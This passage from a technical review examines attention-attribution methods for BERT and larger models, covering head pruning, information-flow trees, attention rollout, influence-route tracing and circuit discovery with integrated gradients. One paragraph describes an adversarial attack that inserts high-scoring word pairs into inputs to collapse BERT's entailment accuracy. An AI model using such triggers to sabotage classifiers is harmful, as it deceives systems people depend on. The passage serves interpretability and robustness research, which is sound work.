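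The missing experiment would vary one difference at a time. The gradient can be taken at 20 points or only at the last one, a map can be turned into a number by taking its maximum, its plain sum or the absolute value of its sum, and the target can be the probability or the loss. Together these choices give twelve rankings of the same heads. Hao and colleagues compared only two, which differ in all three respects. Comparing the six pairs that differ only in the gradient would show the effect of the path.

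All twelve rankings can be computed from the gradients that AttAttr already produces. The last of its 20 points is the model's actual state, so the single-point version needs no extra run. The gradient of the loss is $-1/F$ times the gradient of the probability $F$, so dividing each gradient by the probability at its point gives the loss versions, up to a sign. This only requires storing each point's gradient and probability before averaging. Adding the logit as a third target would require more backward passes, but it would test whether a better choice of target makes integration unnecessary.

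Each ranking should then be used to remove the same numbers of heads from the same fine-tuned models. Repeating the test with several fine-tuning runs and several draws of the 200 examples would show how much the rankings vary by chance. The test should also include two kinds of random pruning, one unrestricted and one that keeps as many heads in each layer as AttAttr does. If AttAttr beats the unrestricted kind but not the layer-matched kind, its scores are useful only for deciding how many heads to keep in each layer.

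The pruning level at which any gain appears would also help explain its cause. If integration helps by finding redundant heads within a layer, its advantage should be small when only a few heads are pruned and grow as whole groups of redundant heads risk being removed. An advantage already present after the first few removals would suggest a different cause, such as the weighting of examples.

Most of the material for this experiment exists. The released code, *attattr*, comes with example datasets, fine-tuned models, and separate scripts for pruning with AttAttr and with the Taylor score. Both scripts accept the same fine-tuned model. The main obstacle may be the code's age, since it requires PyTorch 1.1.0, from 2019.

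### Heads that matter for several tasks

Hao and colleagues also asked whether the same heads are important for different tasks. For pairs of datasets, they computed the Pearson correlation between all the heads' scores on one dataset and their scores on the other. The scores for MNLI, RTE and MRPC were highly correlated, while the important heads for SST-2 differed from those for RTE and MRPC. They conclude that fine-tuning uses the same subset of heads for similar tasks.

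The correlation might also reflect the format of the input as much as the similarity of the tasks. MNLI, RTE and MRPC all consist of sentence pairs, while SST-2 has single sentences. A head that compares words across the separator between two sentences could be important in all three pair tasks, but in SST-2 there is no second sentence to compare. A sentence-pair task unrelated to entailment or paraphrase would help distinguish the two explanations, as would a second single-sentence task.

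All four models also start from the same pretrained BERT. A head may already compare sentences before fine-tuning, so its importance in several tasks doesn't mean that fine-tuning changed it in the same way each time. Testing whether it did would require comparing the heads before and after fine-tuning.

A high Pearson correlation can also come from very few heads. Suppose the scores on two datasets are unrelated, with a standard deviation of 0.01, except that two of the 144 heads score 0.10 higher on both. The correlation is then about 0.58, even though the other 142 heads are ordered independently on the two datasets. A rank correlation would be less sensitive to such outliers and more relevant to pruning, which uses only the order of the heads. A direct test would be to prune the RTE model with scores from MNLI and compare the loss in accuracy with that from using its own scores. Using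 MNLI scores would be useful in practice because RTE has far fewer labelled examples.

### Scores that go stale

AttAttr computes its scores once, on the full model, and uses them to remove up to 130 heads. Guo and Sheridan argue that such scores become outdated during pruning, so their method, Greedy-Gnorm, computes new scores after every removal.

They score each head by multiplying three numbers:

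$$S_h = G_{Q,h}\,G_{K,h}\,G_{V,h}.$$

Each factor is the Euclidean norm of a gradient, averaged over examples. The gradients measure how the size of the model's output vector responds to changes in the head's query, key and value matrices. Computing them doesn't require labels, so a head can score high whether it supports right or wrong answers.

The product can underrate a head whose softmax is saturated, because the query and key gradients are then close to zero. A head with norms of 0.001, 0.001 and 5 scores 0.000005, far below the 0.001 of a head with three norms of 0.1. The first head would be pruned early, even if the information it passes on is essential.

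The method still removed many heads with only a moderate loss of performance in most of the four models that Guo and Sheridan tested. The head counts in this table are calculated from their parameter counts.

| Model and task | Heads removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, financial sentiment | 117 of 144 | 96.82% | 90.08% |
| RoBERTa, sentiment of tweets | 245 of 384 | 87.80% | 86.40% |
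| XLM-RoBERTa, language identification | 105 of 144 | 99.73% | 90.97% |
| ALBERT, MNLI | 3 of 12 | 84.48% | 77.76% |

ALBERT uses the same 12 heads in all 12 layers, so removing three of them removes a quarter of the heads in every layer. This lowers its accuracy almost as much as removing four fifths of the heads lowers BERT's. The tasks differ too much to compare these results with AttAttr's 60% on MNLI. BERT kept 27 heads here instead of 14, and classifying the sentiment of financial news may require much less interaction between words than judging entailment does.

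Guo and Sheridan compare Greedy-Gnorm with attention entropy, with random pruning, and with removing heads in the reverse order of either score. Removing the heads with the highest Greedy-Gnorm scores first made accuracy collapse quickly, so the scores contain information about importance. Pruning with Greedy-Gnorm usually reduced accuracy more slowly than random pruning, although removing some of RoBERTa's heads sometimes improved its accuracy. They restate AttAttr's formula as an example of a score computed only once but do not test it.

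Their experiments also don't show how much recomputing the scores helps. The entropy scores are computed once and the Greedy-Gnorm scores after every removal, so the two methods differ both in what they measure and in how often. They don't test a version of Greedy-Gnorm that computes its scores only once. Their direct evidence that scores become outdated is that removing one head changes the gradients in other layers. We should expect this in any network whose layers depend on each other, and the order of the heads might still stay much the same.

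A compromise that takes less computation is to recompute the scores once per layer. *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* (2025) scores the heads of a layer with a Taylor criterion, removes a fixed number of them, and computes new gradients before moving on to the next layer. This schedule would suit AttAttr well because a full set of AttAttr scores already takes a separate path for each layer. One could compute each path just before pruning its layer, on the model as it then stands, and still need only twelve paths. One would also not have to compare heads from different layers, whose scores are shares of different totals. However, one would have to decide in advance how many heads to remove from each layer.

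### Masking heads in larger models

For larger language models, Sheth and colleagues score heads by ablation instead of gradients. They split their 384 to 768 reasoning problems into three or five groups and take the median of the groups' results, to keep a few extreme examples from dominating.

Sheth and colleagues use these scores to prune individual weights rather than whole heads, because Llama-3 and Mistral share keys and values among several heads, which makes it awkward to remove a single one. They convert the scores into importance factors between 1 and 10, multiply the size of every weight in a head by that head's factor, and set the weights with the smallest products to zero. A weight in the most important head is therefore pruned later than a weight up to ten times larger in the least important head. Weights in the feed-forward networks get the average factor of the heads in their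 layer.

The table compares this method, Causal Attribution Pruning (CAP), with Wanda, a common method that scores each weight by multiplying its size by the typical size of its input. The results are the percentages of questions that Llama-3-8B answered correctly in school mathematics (GSM8K), multi-step common-sense reasoning (StrategyQA) and science (ARC-Challenge).

| Weights removed | GSM8K, CAP / Wanda | StrategyQA, CAP / Wanda | ARC-Challenge, CAP / Wanda |
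|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5 | 69.5 | 81.1 |
| 10% | 71.5 / 59.5 | 65.5 / 65.0 | 74.2 / 68.7 |
| 20% | 65.4 / 72.1 | 63.1 / 60.5 | 70.8 / 43.9 |
| 50% | 0.5 / 1.7 | 6.9 / 51.7 | 30.1 / 8.5 |

CAP wins most of the comparisons with 10% and 20% of the weights removed, once by a very wide margin, but some scores are erratic. Wanda's GSM8K score rises from 59.5 to 72.1 as it removes more weights. In Mistral, CAP scores 34.2 on ARC-Challenge with 10% of the weights removed and 52.6 with half removed. Only the final line of each response is scored, so changes in how the model formats its answer may explain part of these swings.

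Sheth and colleagues also tried removing whole heads according to the same scores. They call this brittle because accuracy fell sharply once a few important heads were removed by mistake, but they give no figures. Such mistakes would be expected from scores computed by testing each head with all the others in place, since these scores miss redundant heads. The comparison includes neither AttAttr nor any other gradient score, so it remains open whether a joint path would prevent these mistakes.

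### Integrated gradients for pruning neurons

*SInGE* (2022) uses path integration to prune individual neurons instead of heads. It treats a single gradient as too local for pruning, so it adds up a pruning criterion along a path from a neuron's current weights down to zero. The result can differ from integrated gradients if the criterion is the size of the gradient, because positive and negative slopes then cannot cancel. Suppose the slope is 1 on the first half of a path of length one and −1 on the second half. The output is the same at both ends, so integrated gradients gives a score of 0, which is correct for complete removal. Adding up the size of the slope gives 1.

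Ali, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models*, also prune with integrated gradients, but they remove the neurons with the highest scores. They think some of these neurons drive confident answers through shortcuts that do not carry over to a new task. They scale the neurons' weights from zero to their actual values and attribute the model's highest logit, whether or not it corresponds to the correct answer. A high score therefore marks a neuron that supports the model's current answer. AttAttr attributes the probability of the correct label, so its high scores mark connections that help the model answer correctly, and removing those first would be destructive.

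Ali and colleagues use only ten examples to score the neurons and to choose a single layer and the share of its neurons to remove. Pruning Llama-2-7B this way raised its accuracy from 70.52% to 78.12% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and from 88.63% to 93.54% on SST-2. Removing random neurons barely changed either result. Part of the gain could come from the search over layers and shares, unless the random sets went through the same search.

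Their formula describes scaling one neuron at a time, but scoring all 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B took 4.68 seconds per example, too little time to compute a separate path for each one. The program presumably scales many neurons together, as AttAttr does with the heads of a layer. If so, the scores divide up a joint effect and do not predict the effect of removing a single neuron. Ali and colleagues compare their method with random pruning and with several ways of adapting a model without pruning, but not with a ranking by a single gradient. Their gains therefore leave open, as AttAttr's result on MNLI does, whether one gradient at the model's actual state would have picked out much the same components.

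## Building information-flow trees from token-pair scores

Pruning reduces an attribution map to one number per head, discarding the scores of individual token pairs. Hao and colleagues also use those scores directly to draw a tree of the connections that contribute most to one prediction. They present the tree as showing how information flows from the input words to BERT's prediction.

### How the tree is built

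The first step is to sum the attribution maps of each layer's twelve heads into one matrix, where $a^l_{ij}$ is the total score for token $i$ attending to token $j$ in layer $l$. A connection becomes a candidate for the tree if its score is above $\tau$ times the layer's largest score. Hao and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.4 in the first eleven layers. They set it to 0 in the last layer because almost all connections between CLS and other tokens there have positive scores.

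The tree should combine a high total score with a small number of edges. If $E^l$ is the set of edges chosen from the candidates in layer $l$, the objective is

$$\max_{E^1,\dots,E^{12}}\; \sum_{l}\sum_{(i,j)\in E^l} a^l_{ij} \;-\; \lambda\sum_l |E^l| ,$$

where $\lambda$ is the price of an edge. Taken literally, this has an easy solution, which is to keep every candidate with a score above $\lambda$. It becomes a hard problem only if the edges must also form a tree, a condition that the formula leaves out. Hao and colleagues use a greedy procedure instead of solving it exactly. $\lambda$ plays no part in that procedure, so $\tau$ alone controls how many candidates there are.

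The procedure gives every token one of three states: NotAppear, Appear or Fixed.

1. Set all tokens to NotAppear.
2. For each token, add up its scores for drawing on other tokens, over all layers. Put the token with the largest sum at the top of the tree and set it to Appear.
3. Go down from layer 11 to layer 1. In each layer, go through the candidates $(i,j)$. If $i$ is in the tree and $j$ is still at NotAppear, add the edge and set $j$ to Appear. If $i$ was at Appear, set it to Fixed.
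4. Add CLS and connect it to every token in the tree.

In the published pseudocode, Appear and Fixed have the same effect on which edges enter the tree, so the distinction may only help with drawing the tree. After the last step, a token can pass information both to the token above it and to CLS, so the result is not strictly a tree.

### An example with four tokens and three layers

Suppose a three-layer model reads CLS followed by "not very funny" and classifies the review as negative. The table gives invented scores, summed over heads. Pairs not listed score zero.

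| Connection | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "funny" draws on "not" | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0 |
| "funny" draws on "very" | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0 |
| "not" draws on "very" | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0 |
| CLS draws on "funny" | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| CLS draws on "not" | 0 | 0 | 0.06 |
| CLS draws on "very" | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |

In layer 1 the threshold is $0.4 \times 0.25 = 0.10$, and only the connection from "not" to "very" passes it. In layer 2 the threshold is 0.08, and both connections of "funny" pass.

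The sums used to choose the top token are 0.37 for "funny", 0.28 for "not", 0 for "very" and 0.40 for CLS. The pseudocode does not exclude CLS, but putting CLS at the top here would leave the tree with no edges between words, because CLS has no candidates below the last layer. Building a useful tree therefore requires excluding CLS from this step and starting with "funny".

In layer 2, the procedure attaches "not" to "funny" and marks "funny" as Fixed and "not" as Appear. It then attaches "very" to "funny". In layer 1, "not" draws on "very", but "very" is already in the tree, so the procedure skips this edge. Finally, it connects CLS to all three words.

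The two edges between words have a total score of 0.30. A better tree would attach "not" to "funny" in layer 2 and "very" to "not" in layer 1, for a total of 0.45 with the same number of edges. The greedy procedure misses this tree because it attaches "very" through a weak edge in a higher layer before it reaches the strong edge in layer 1.

The procedure can also join edges into a path that information couldn't follow. If "funny" attends to "not" and "not" attends to "very" in layer 2, and both edges are candidates, the procedure could add one after the other, linking "very" to "funny" through "not". But each layer's attention uses the token vectors as they were before that layer, so whatever "not" receives from "very" in layer 2 can't reach "funny" before layer 3.

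### What the trees show in BERT

Hao and colleagues show two trees, the first for an MNLI sentence pair that BERT correctly labels as entailment. Near the bottom of this tree, most edges connect words within the same sentence, and information gathers at "supplement" in the first sentence and "extra" in the second. Higher up, information flows to "supplement" from "add something extra", which means nearly the same. The second tree is for a positive film review from SST-2. The words of "seldom has a movie so closely" lead to "has", those of "the spirit of a man and his work" lead to "spirit", and both groups lead to the verb "matched".

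Two examples can't show how often BERT's trees make sense, though both are easy to follow. The accompanying quantitative check removes whole heads rather than the edges of a tree, so it doesn't test whether the prediction depends on those edges.

Hao and colleagues plotted the distance between linked tokens in each layer across many examples. On SST-2, the distance grows steadily from the bottom layer to the top. On MNLI, the links are fairly short in the first two layers and in layers 6 to 8, and much longer in the top three. They conclude that BERT first encodes each sentence locally and then matches the two sentences against each other.

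That reading fits the top and bottom of the MNLI plot better than the short links in the middle. The tree-building procedure may also affect the distances. Each token enters the tree once, at the highest layer where an edge can connect it, so lower layers can only add tokens not already in the tree. If the plot includes the last layer, that layer's links all run to CLS at the start of the text, so they are long for any task. Plotting the distances of all candidates before building the trees would avoid the restriction on lower layers, but not the effect of CLS.

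Hao and colleagues also used the token pairs to attack the model. From 3,000 examples, they took the pairs with the largest scores in any layer and inserted the same words into other texts at the same relative positions. Adding "with" and "math" to the second sentence reduced accuracy on MNLI's entailment examples from 82.87% to 0.80%. The scores clearly identify words that strongly influence BERT. However, accuracy was measured against the original labels, and a sentence with "math" added may no longer follow from the first. Showing that the connection between the words matters would also require inserting them one at a time.

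### Links between concepts in commonsense questions

*On Commonsense Cues in BERT for Solving Commonsense Tasks* used the same kind of score to test whether BERT relies on the link from an answer to a concept in the question. The questions come from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice dataset built on ConceptNet, a graph of everyday facts such as "birds live in the countryside". Each question contains a concept from the graph ("bird"), and the correct answer is another concept connected to it, as are two of the four wrong answers. BERT reads the question with each answer in turn and chooses the answer with the highest score.

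They first checked, for each head on 1,147 questions, whether the answer gave more attention weight to the question's concept than to any other word in the question. The best head did so in 46.8% of cases before fine-tuning and 49.2% after, compared with 10.5% for random weights. The average over all heads was 12.4% before and 17.4% after. So a few heads already linked related concepts after pretraining, but most did little better than chance.

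Next, they noted which of the five answers to each question had the strongest link to the question's concept. In the top layer, averaged over heads, this answer matched BERT's choice in 45.9% of cases by attention weights and 35.7% by integrated gradients, compared with 20% by chance. BERT got all 36 questions right when the attention weights of all twelve heads favoured the correct answer, but only 20.9% of the 158 questions where none did. The researchers also removed heads, and accuracy fell much faster when they started with those whose links were most accurate. They conclude that BERT uses commonsense knowledge to answer the questions and that fine-tuning strengthens this. Simple word association seems an unlikely alternative, because the answer that appeared most often with the question's concept in Wikipedia was correct in only 18.2% of cases.

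The results for the top layer are puzzling, though. Only the CLS row of that layer's attention maps can affect the prediction, so the integrated gradient of a link from an answer token to a question token should be zero for all five answers. The figure of 35.7% may come from a different layer or a different output than the description suggests. For the attention weights, the agreement can only be a correlation, probably because information from lower layers influences both the link and the answer. Removing heads is better evidence because it changes the model, although it also removes everything else those heads do.

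### Why linked edges need not form a path

Building a tree also requires combining scores across heads and layers. If the connection between two tokens scores 0.20 in one head and −0.18 in another, the sum of 0.02 will probably fall below the threshold, and the tree will omit the pair even though both connections are strong. Connections that count against the prediction never appear, because negative sums are always below the threshold. The threshold is also relative to each layer's largest score, so an edge that scores 0.001 in an unimportant layer can look the same as one that scores 0.3 elsewhere.

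In the higher layers, a position no longer stands for the word shown there in the tree. Each layer mixes information from other tokens into every position, so by layer 10 the position of "supplement" may contain information from both sentences. Abnar and Zuidema (2020) show this in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, using a six-layer transformer that predicts whether a missing verb is singular or plural. They replaced one input word at a time with an unknown-word token and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. In layer 1, ranking the words by the attention weights of CLS gave a similar order to ranking them by this change, with an average rank correlation of 0.69 over 2,000 sentences. In layer 3, the correlation was −0.11.

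The most serious problem is that AttAttr scores each layer separately. Suppose token B draws on token A in layer 5 with weight $x$, and token C draws on token B in layer 9 with weight $y$. Both weights are 1. Consider two possible models:

$$F_1 = 0.3x + 0.3y, \qquad F_2 = 0.3xy .$$

The two connections contribute independently in $F_1$, so the output doesn't depend on information travelling from A through B to C, whereas the whole effect in $F_2$ requires both connections. When AttAttr scales the weight in one layer, the weight in the other stays at 1, so each connection scores 0.3 in both models and the trees are identical. Removing both connections would distinguish the models, because the output would fall by 0.6 in $F_1$ and by 0.3 in $F_2$.

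A tree also leaves out the residual connections and the feed-forward networks. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) uses "information flow" only for what its scoring method computes, not for how the model's vectors change, and this restricted use also suits AttAttr's trees.

### Multiplying attention weights across layers

Abnar and Zuidema propose two ways to follow attention from the last layer back to the input words. Both average the attention maps of a layer's heads and mix the result equally with the identity matrix, which stands for the residual connection. Attention rollout then multiplies these matrices:

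$$R = W_L W_{L-1}\cdots W_1, \qquad W_l = \tfrac12\big(\bar A_l + I\big).$$

If "not" attends to "very" with a weight of 0.6 in layer 1 and "funny" attends to "not" with a weight of 0.5 in layer 2, the halved weights are 0.30 and 0.25, and the route from "funny" through "not" to "very" contributes $0.30 \times 0.25 = 0.075$. Rollout adds up the contributions of all routes between two tokens. Attention flow instead treats the weights as capacities and computes the largest possible flow through the whole network. A single route then carries as much as its smallest weight allows, here 0.25.

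In the last layer of the verb model, the effects of replacing words had a correlation of 0.71 with rollout, 0.70 with attention flow and 0.29 with raw attention weights. But in DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, fine-tuned on SST-2, all three methods correlated only weakly with input gradients, another measure of importance (0.13, 0.14 and 0.09). Rollout and flow account for token mixing and residual connections, but they ignore the value vectors and the feed-forward networks. Unlike AttAttr's scores, their results don't depend on which label is being explained. *Generalized Attention Flow* (2025) keeps the flow computation but replaces the raw attention weights with other capacities, which can include gradients.

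Adding up routes works badly in models that generate text. Each token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so an early token has many more routes to the last position than a late one. *RIFT* (Jin, Dong and Li, 2026) calculates that in a model with 28 layers, the token just before the last position has 28 routes to it, and a token 100 positions back has about $3 \times 10^{27}$. The paper also tested attention flow on Qwen3 models, and in 383 of 384 prompts it ranked the tokens exactly from earliest to latest. BERT does not have this imbalance because all its tokens can attend to each other.

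Jin and colleagues instead score a token by the single route to the answer with the lowest total resistance, where each step's resistance is one divided by its entry in $W_l$. On 576 prompts from four models, the average correlation between these scores and the effects of replacing tokens ranged from 0.52 to 0.68 across datasets, well above the correlations for rollout and attention flow.

In 94 to 100% of prompts, the best route from the token with the answer stayed at that token's position and then jumped straight to the last position. The measure favours such routes because the penalty for staying in place is only 1 to 2 per layer, while the penalty for a jump across an attention weight of 0.1 is 20. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that information usually moves from word to word, as it does in AttAttr's trees.

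### Following influence through BERT

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT*, measure routes with gradients. The chain rule splits the gradient of the output with respect to an input word into a sum over all routes through the network. Each route contributes the product of the derivatives along it. Lu and colleagues average these products along a straight path from the embedding of a mask token to the word's actual embedding, as integrated gradients does:

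$$\mathcal{I}(\pi) = \int_0^1 \prod_{k} \frac{\partial \pi_k}{\partial \pi_{k-1}}\, d\alpha ,$$

where $\pi_0, \pi_1, \dots$ are the points on the route. If C ignores what B received from A, the product of derivatives from A to C is zero. The method can therefore distinguish a real route from two unrelated connections, which AttAttr's trees cannot do.

BERT has too many routes to test them all, so Lu and colleagues start with all the routes from a word to the output, then fix one position per layer, choosing the one with the largest influence. In a finer version, they also choose one of the layer's heads or the residual connection. Like Hao and colleagues' procedure, this search is greedy and does not guarantee the best result.

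They applied it to grammatical agreement in a six-layer BERT and to sentiment in BERT-base, using 220 short sentences from SST-2. On average, 75.4% of the steps in the finer routes were residual connections. For instance, information about whether "farmer" was singular or plural stayed at that word's position through most of the network, then moved through one attention head in the last layer, the only step that AttAttr's trees would show.

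To test the routes, Lu and colleagues set every position outside them to zero and ran the model again. Accuracy was between 0.96 and 1.00 on the seven tasks, while routes chosen by attention weight scored close to chance, at 0.47 to 0.65. But on one task about the gender of reflexive pronouns, the reduced model reached 0.99 and the full model only 0.73. For the grammar tasks, the search maximises the score of the correct answer over the wrong one and the test keeps only words with a positive influence, so the reduced model has an advantage because the correct answer is used to select what it keeps. The finer routes, which keep a single head or residual connection at each step, were much less accurate, at 0.56 to 0.89.

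Each route also accounts for only part of a word's influence. The chosen positions carried 22 to 33% of the positive influence in the grammar tasks but 7% in the sentiment task, where the finer routes carried only 1%. The sentiment result matters for Hao and colleagues' SST-2 tree, which explains the same task in a model of the same size. If sentiment travels along many weak routes, a tree with one place for each word can show only a small part of them.

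### Trees with residual and feed-forward edges

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, also build a graph from the top down, but give every token a separate node in each layer. The same word can therefore appear many times, and edges in neighbouring layers meet at the same vector. The graph includes edges for residual connections and feed-forward networks. Starting from the final vector, the procedure keeps each incoming edge whose importance exceeds a threshold, then repeats this for the nodes at the lower ends of those edges.

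Importance depends on how close a contribution comes to the vector it helps to form. If $y$ is the sum of contributions $z_1, \dots, z_m$, then

$$\mathrm{proximity}(z_j, y) = \max\big(\lVert y\rVert_1 - \lVert y - z_j\rVert_1,\; 0\big),$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the sizes of a vector's entries. Each proximity divided by the total gives the importance. For example, if the residual connection contributes (3, 0) and a head contributes (1, 1), their sum is (4, 1), with a size of 5. The proximities are $5 - 2 = 3$ and $5 - 3 = 2$, so the importances are 0.6 and 0.4.

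This takes one forward pass and no gradients. Ferrando and Voita compared the result in GPT-2 with circuits that other researchers had found by activation patching. For the sentences about Mary and John, the routes they found contained mostly the same heads as the circuits, plus several that were active in nearly every text. Subtracting the results for a contrasting set of sentences removed those general heads. Their analysis took 5 seconds on a task that takes an automatic patching method 8 minutes.

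They also found that the vector for the first full stop in a text passes through most layers of Llama 2 almost unchanged, and that later tokens use it much like a beginning-of-sequence token. A tree made only of attention edges could not show the vector passing through those layers.

However, the importance score describes how a vector was formed. Unlike AttAttr's gradients, it does not account for whether the prediction depends on that vector. *Harmonic Circuit* (2026) uses a variant of these routes for models that generate music. It sums the outputs of all heads between two positions before measuring their effect on the receiving vector, so contributions that cancel in the model also cancel in the score.

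*LIG* tests whether attributions measured separately for two steps can be combined within a single layer of BERT. It uses integrated gradients to measure each token's share in a head's output and that head's share in the layer's output. It then multiplies the two shares, sums the products over the heads, and compares the result with integrated gradients for the whole layer. Agreement depended mainly on the baseline for the attention step, and was best when that baseline was the receiving token's own vector. AttAttr does not run a comparable check on its trees, which join edges across eleven layers.

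*Attention as a Routing Graph* (2026) offers a simple test that would suit information-flow trees. It traces a model's answer back through the attention weights, keeps a small set of edges, and compares the effect of ablating them with the effect of ablating the same number of random edges. For AttAttr, the random edges should come from the same layers as the tree's edges. To test whether two linked edges form a path, one could also ablate them separately and together. If the separate effects add up to the joint effect, as in $F_1$, there is no sign that the second edge passes on what the first one delivers.

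## Accuracy against real interventions, and computing cost

AttAttr takes far more computation than the Taylor score, and about three times as much as ablating every head of BERT-base, but it gives a score for each pair of tokens and divides each layer's joint effect among its heads. Integration predicts the effects of real interventions better than a single gradient for some interventions but not others.

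### Passes per example

Integrated gradients with 20 points for each of twelve layers takes 240 forward-and-backward passes per example, compared with one for the Taylor score and 144 extra forward passes for ablation.

A program can skip part of this work by starting each pass at the scaled layer, using the recorded vectors, and stopping backpropagation there. Scaling layer 1 still requires running all 12 layers at every point, but scaling layer 2 requires only 11, and scaling layer 12 requires only one. The total per point is 78 layers instead of 144, so the 240 passes take as much computation as 130 complete ones. Ablation can also start at the layer of the ablated head.

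| Computation | Runs per example | Equivalent complete runs | Backward pass in each run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor score | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Ablating every head | 144 | 78 | no |
| AttAttr, 20 points | 240 | 130 | yes |
| One path for all 144 head gates, 20 points | 20 | 20 | yes |
| Ablating every token pair, 128 tokens | 2.4 million | 1.3 million | no |

A backward pass that stops at the activations, without computing gradients for the model's weights, takes about as much arithmetic as a forward pass. AttAttr's 130 runs therefore take about as much computation as 260 forward passes, compared with 78 for ablation. For a single layer, AttAttr with $m$ points takes the equivalent of $2m$ forward passes, while ablation takes one per head. With 20 points, AttAttr takes 40, compared with 12 for ablation in BERT-base and 32 in Llama-3-8B, so its disadvantage shrinks in models with more heads per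 layer.

For BERT, these computations take little time in absolute terms. Hao and colleagues report about one second per 128-token input on an Nvidia V100 graphics card. At that rate, scoring the heads on 200 examples, one at a time, would take less than three and a half minutes. Recomputing the scores after each of 130 removals would take about seven hours.

AttAttr's extra computation is unnecessary if the only question is what happens when a particular head is removed, because ablation gives the exact answer with less than a third of the computation. The extra computation is useful for estimating the effect of every token pair, which would take over two million ablation runs per example, and for dividing a layer's joint effect among its heads, which ablating heads one at a time cannot do.

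### Memory for the attention maps

The memory needed for attention maps grows with the square of the text's length. At 128 tokens, BERT's 144 maps have 2.4 million entries and take up 9 megabytes in standard 32-bit precision. At 512 tokens, the longest text BERT accepts, they take up 151 megabytes. Backpropagation uses the maps of all layers above the scaled one, so a batch with all 20 points for the first layer needs about 3 gigabytes for attention maps alone.

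Storing the maps becomes impractical for larger models and longer texts. Llama-3-8B has 1,024 heads, and on a text of 8,192 tokens their maps have 69 billion entries, or 137 gigabytes at two bytes each. Nearly half of these entries are zero because tokens cannot attend to later ones, but the rest would still fill most of the memory of a large data-centre GPU. Fast attention programs compute the maps in small blocks and never store them whole.

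AttAttr can use such programs too, because it can scale a head's output instead of its attention map. Each token pair's score is $A_{h,ij}(\bar g_i \cdot v_j)$, so a program only has to accumulate $\bar g_i$, the average gradients with respect to the head's output, which have 64 entries per token and head in BERT. It can then compute the attribution maps one at a time. If only head totals matter, it can skip the maps and integrate the gradients with respect to the gates.

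### Too few points

With 20 points, the error can be large if the output rises steeply near the baseline, as with the two redundant heads discussed earlier. For those heads, $F = 1 - e^{-8\alpha}$ along the joint path, and each head's exact score is 0.500. The table compares Hao and colleagues' rule, which uses the end of each interval, with the midpoint rule.

| Points | Score with ends of intervals | Score with midpoints |
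|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.202 | 0.450 |
| 10 | 0.326 | 0.487 |
| 20 | 0.407 | 0.497 |
| 100 | 0.480 | 0.500 |
| 300 | 0.493 | 0.500 |

Five midpoints come closer to the exact score than 20 interval ends, and 20 midpoints come closer than 300 ends. Doubling the number of points roughly halves the error when using interval ends but cuts it to a quarter when using midpoints. With 20 interval ends, the error is large because the earliest point is at $\alpha = 0.05$, where the slope for each head has already fallen from 4 to 2.7. If those 20 gradients have already been computed, adding one at $\alpha = 0$ and giving the two end points half weight raises the score from 0.407 to 0.506.

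The error can also change which heads a program prunes. In this example, both heads lose the same share of their scores, so their order within the layer doesn't change. But if the output rises linearly along another layer's path, that layer's scores aren't reduced. A ranking of all 144 heads would then put the redundant pair too low.

The completeness check would reveal this error, since with 20 interval ends the two scores sum to 19% less than the actual change in output. Measuring this gap takes one more forward pass per layer, with that layer's attention set to zero.

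A small gap doesn't guarantee that each head's score is accurate. Suppose the output depends on two gates as

$$G = \xi_1^2 + 2\xi_2 - \xi_2^2 .$$

On the joint path, the slopes are $2\alpha$ and $2 - 2\alpha$, so each head should score 1. Sampling the slopes at the ends of five equal intervals gives scores of 1.2 and 0.8. These sum to exactly 2, the full change in output, so the gap is zero even though each score is wrong by 20%. A stricter check is to double the number of points and see whether individual scores change.

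### Tests that compare two texts

Most later tests of integrated gradients in language models use a path between two texts, mixing either their embeddings or the resulting activations. AttAttr instead scales attention weights up from zero, so these tests are only indirect evidence about its accuracy. Most of them use activation patching as the reference.

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) uses pairs of sentence openings such as "The keys on the cabinet", which takes a plural verb, and "The key on the cabinet", which takes a singular one. It patches a component with its activation from the second text and measures how much the model's preference for plural verbs changes. If a head's activation is the same on both texts, patching it has no effect, even if ablating it would ruin the prediction.

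Using patching to find which connections between components (edges) matter takes a lot of compute, because each edge needs its own run. Edge attribution patching (EAP) therefore applies attribution patching to edges. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, it multiplies the difference in $u$'s output between the two texts by the gradient of the loss with respect to $v$'s input.

Hanna and colleagues replaced this single gradient with an average over $m$ mixtures of the two texts' embeddings, a method they named EAP-IG:

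$$\hat I_{(u,v)} = (z'_u - z_u)\cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(e' + \tfrac{k}{m}(e - e')\right).$$

Here $e$ and $e'$ are the embeddings of the original and corrupted texts, and $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on them. One run on each mixture gives the gradients for every edge, so the number of runs depends on $m$ and not on the number of edges. They used $m = 5$. The scores need not satisfy completeness, because the path changes the embeddings while the formula uses the difference in activations.

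Averaging also lets EAP-IG use the Kullback–Leibler divergence as the loss, for which the single gradient fails completely. This divergence measures how far the patched model's output distribution is from the original one. On the original text the two distributions are identical, so the divergence is at its minimum of zero and every edge has a zero gradient. The gradients on the mixtures are generally not zero, so EAP-IG can still rank the edges.

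### Circuits from one gradient and from five

Hanna and colleagues used the scores to choose circuits for six tasks in GPT-2 small, and tested the circuits with the same kind of replacement that Zhang, Dong and colleagues later used for EAP-GP. Faithfulness is their term for the share of the model's performance that a circuit preserves.

EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on all six tasks. Their faithfulness was higher by around 0.1 for small circuits on completing a range of years, and by at least 0.2 on naming the country of a given capital. On verb agreement, EAP's circuits had zero faithfulness until they included 1,000 edges, partly because EAP gave a low score to an essential edge from the embeddings to the first feed-forward network. On the sentences about Mary and John, both methods' circuits levelled off at about 0.6, while circuits chosen by real patching quickly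 exceeded 0.8.

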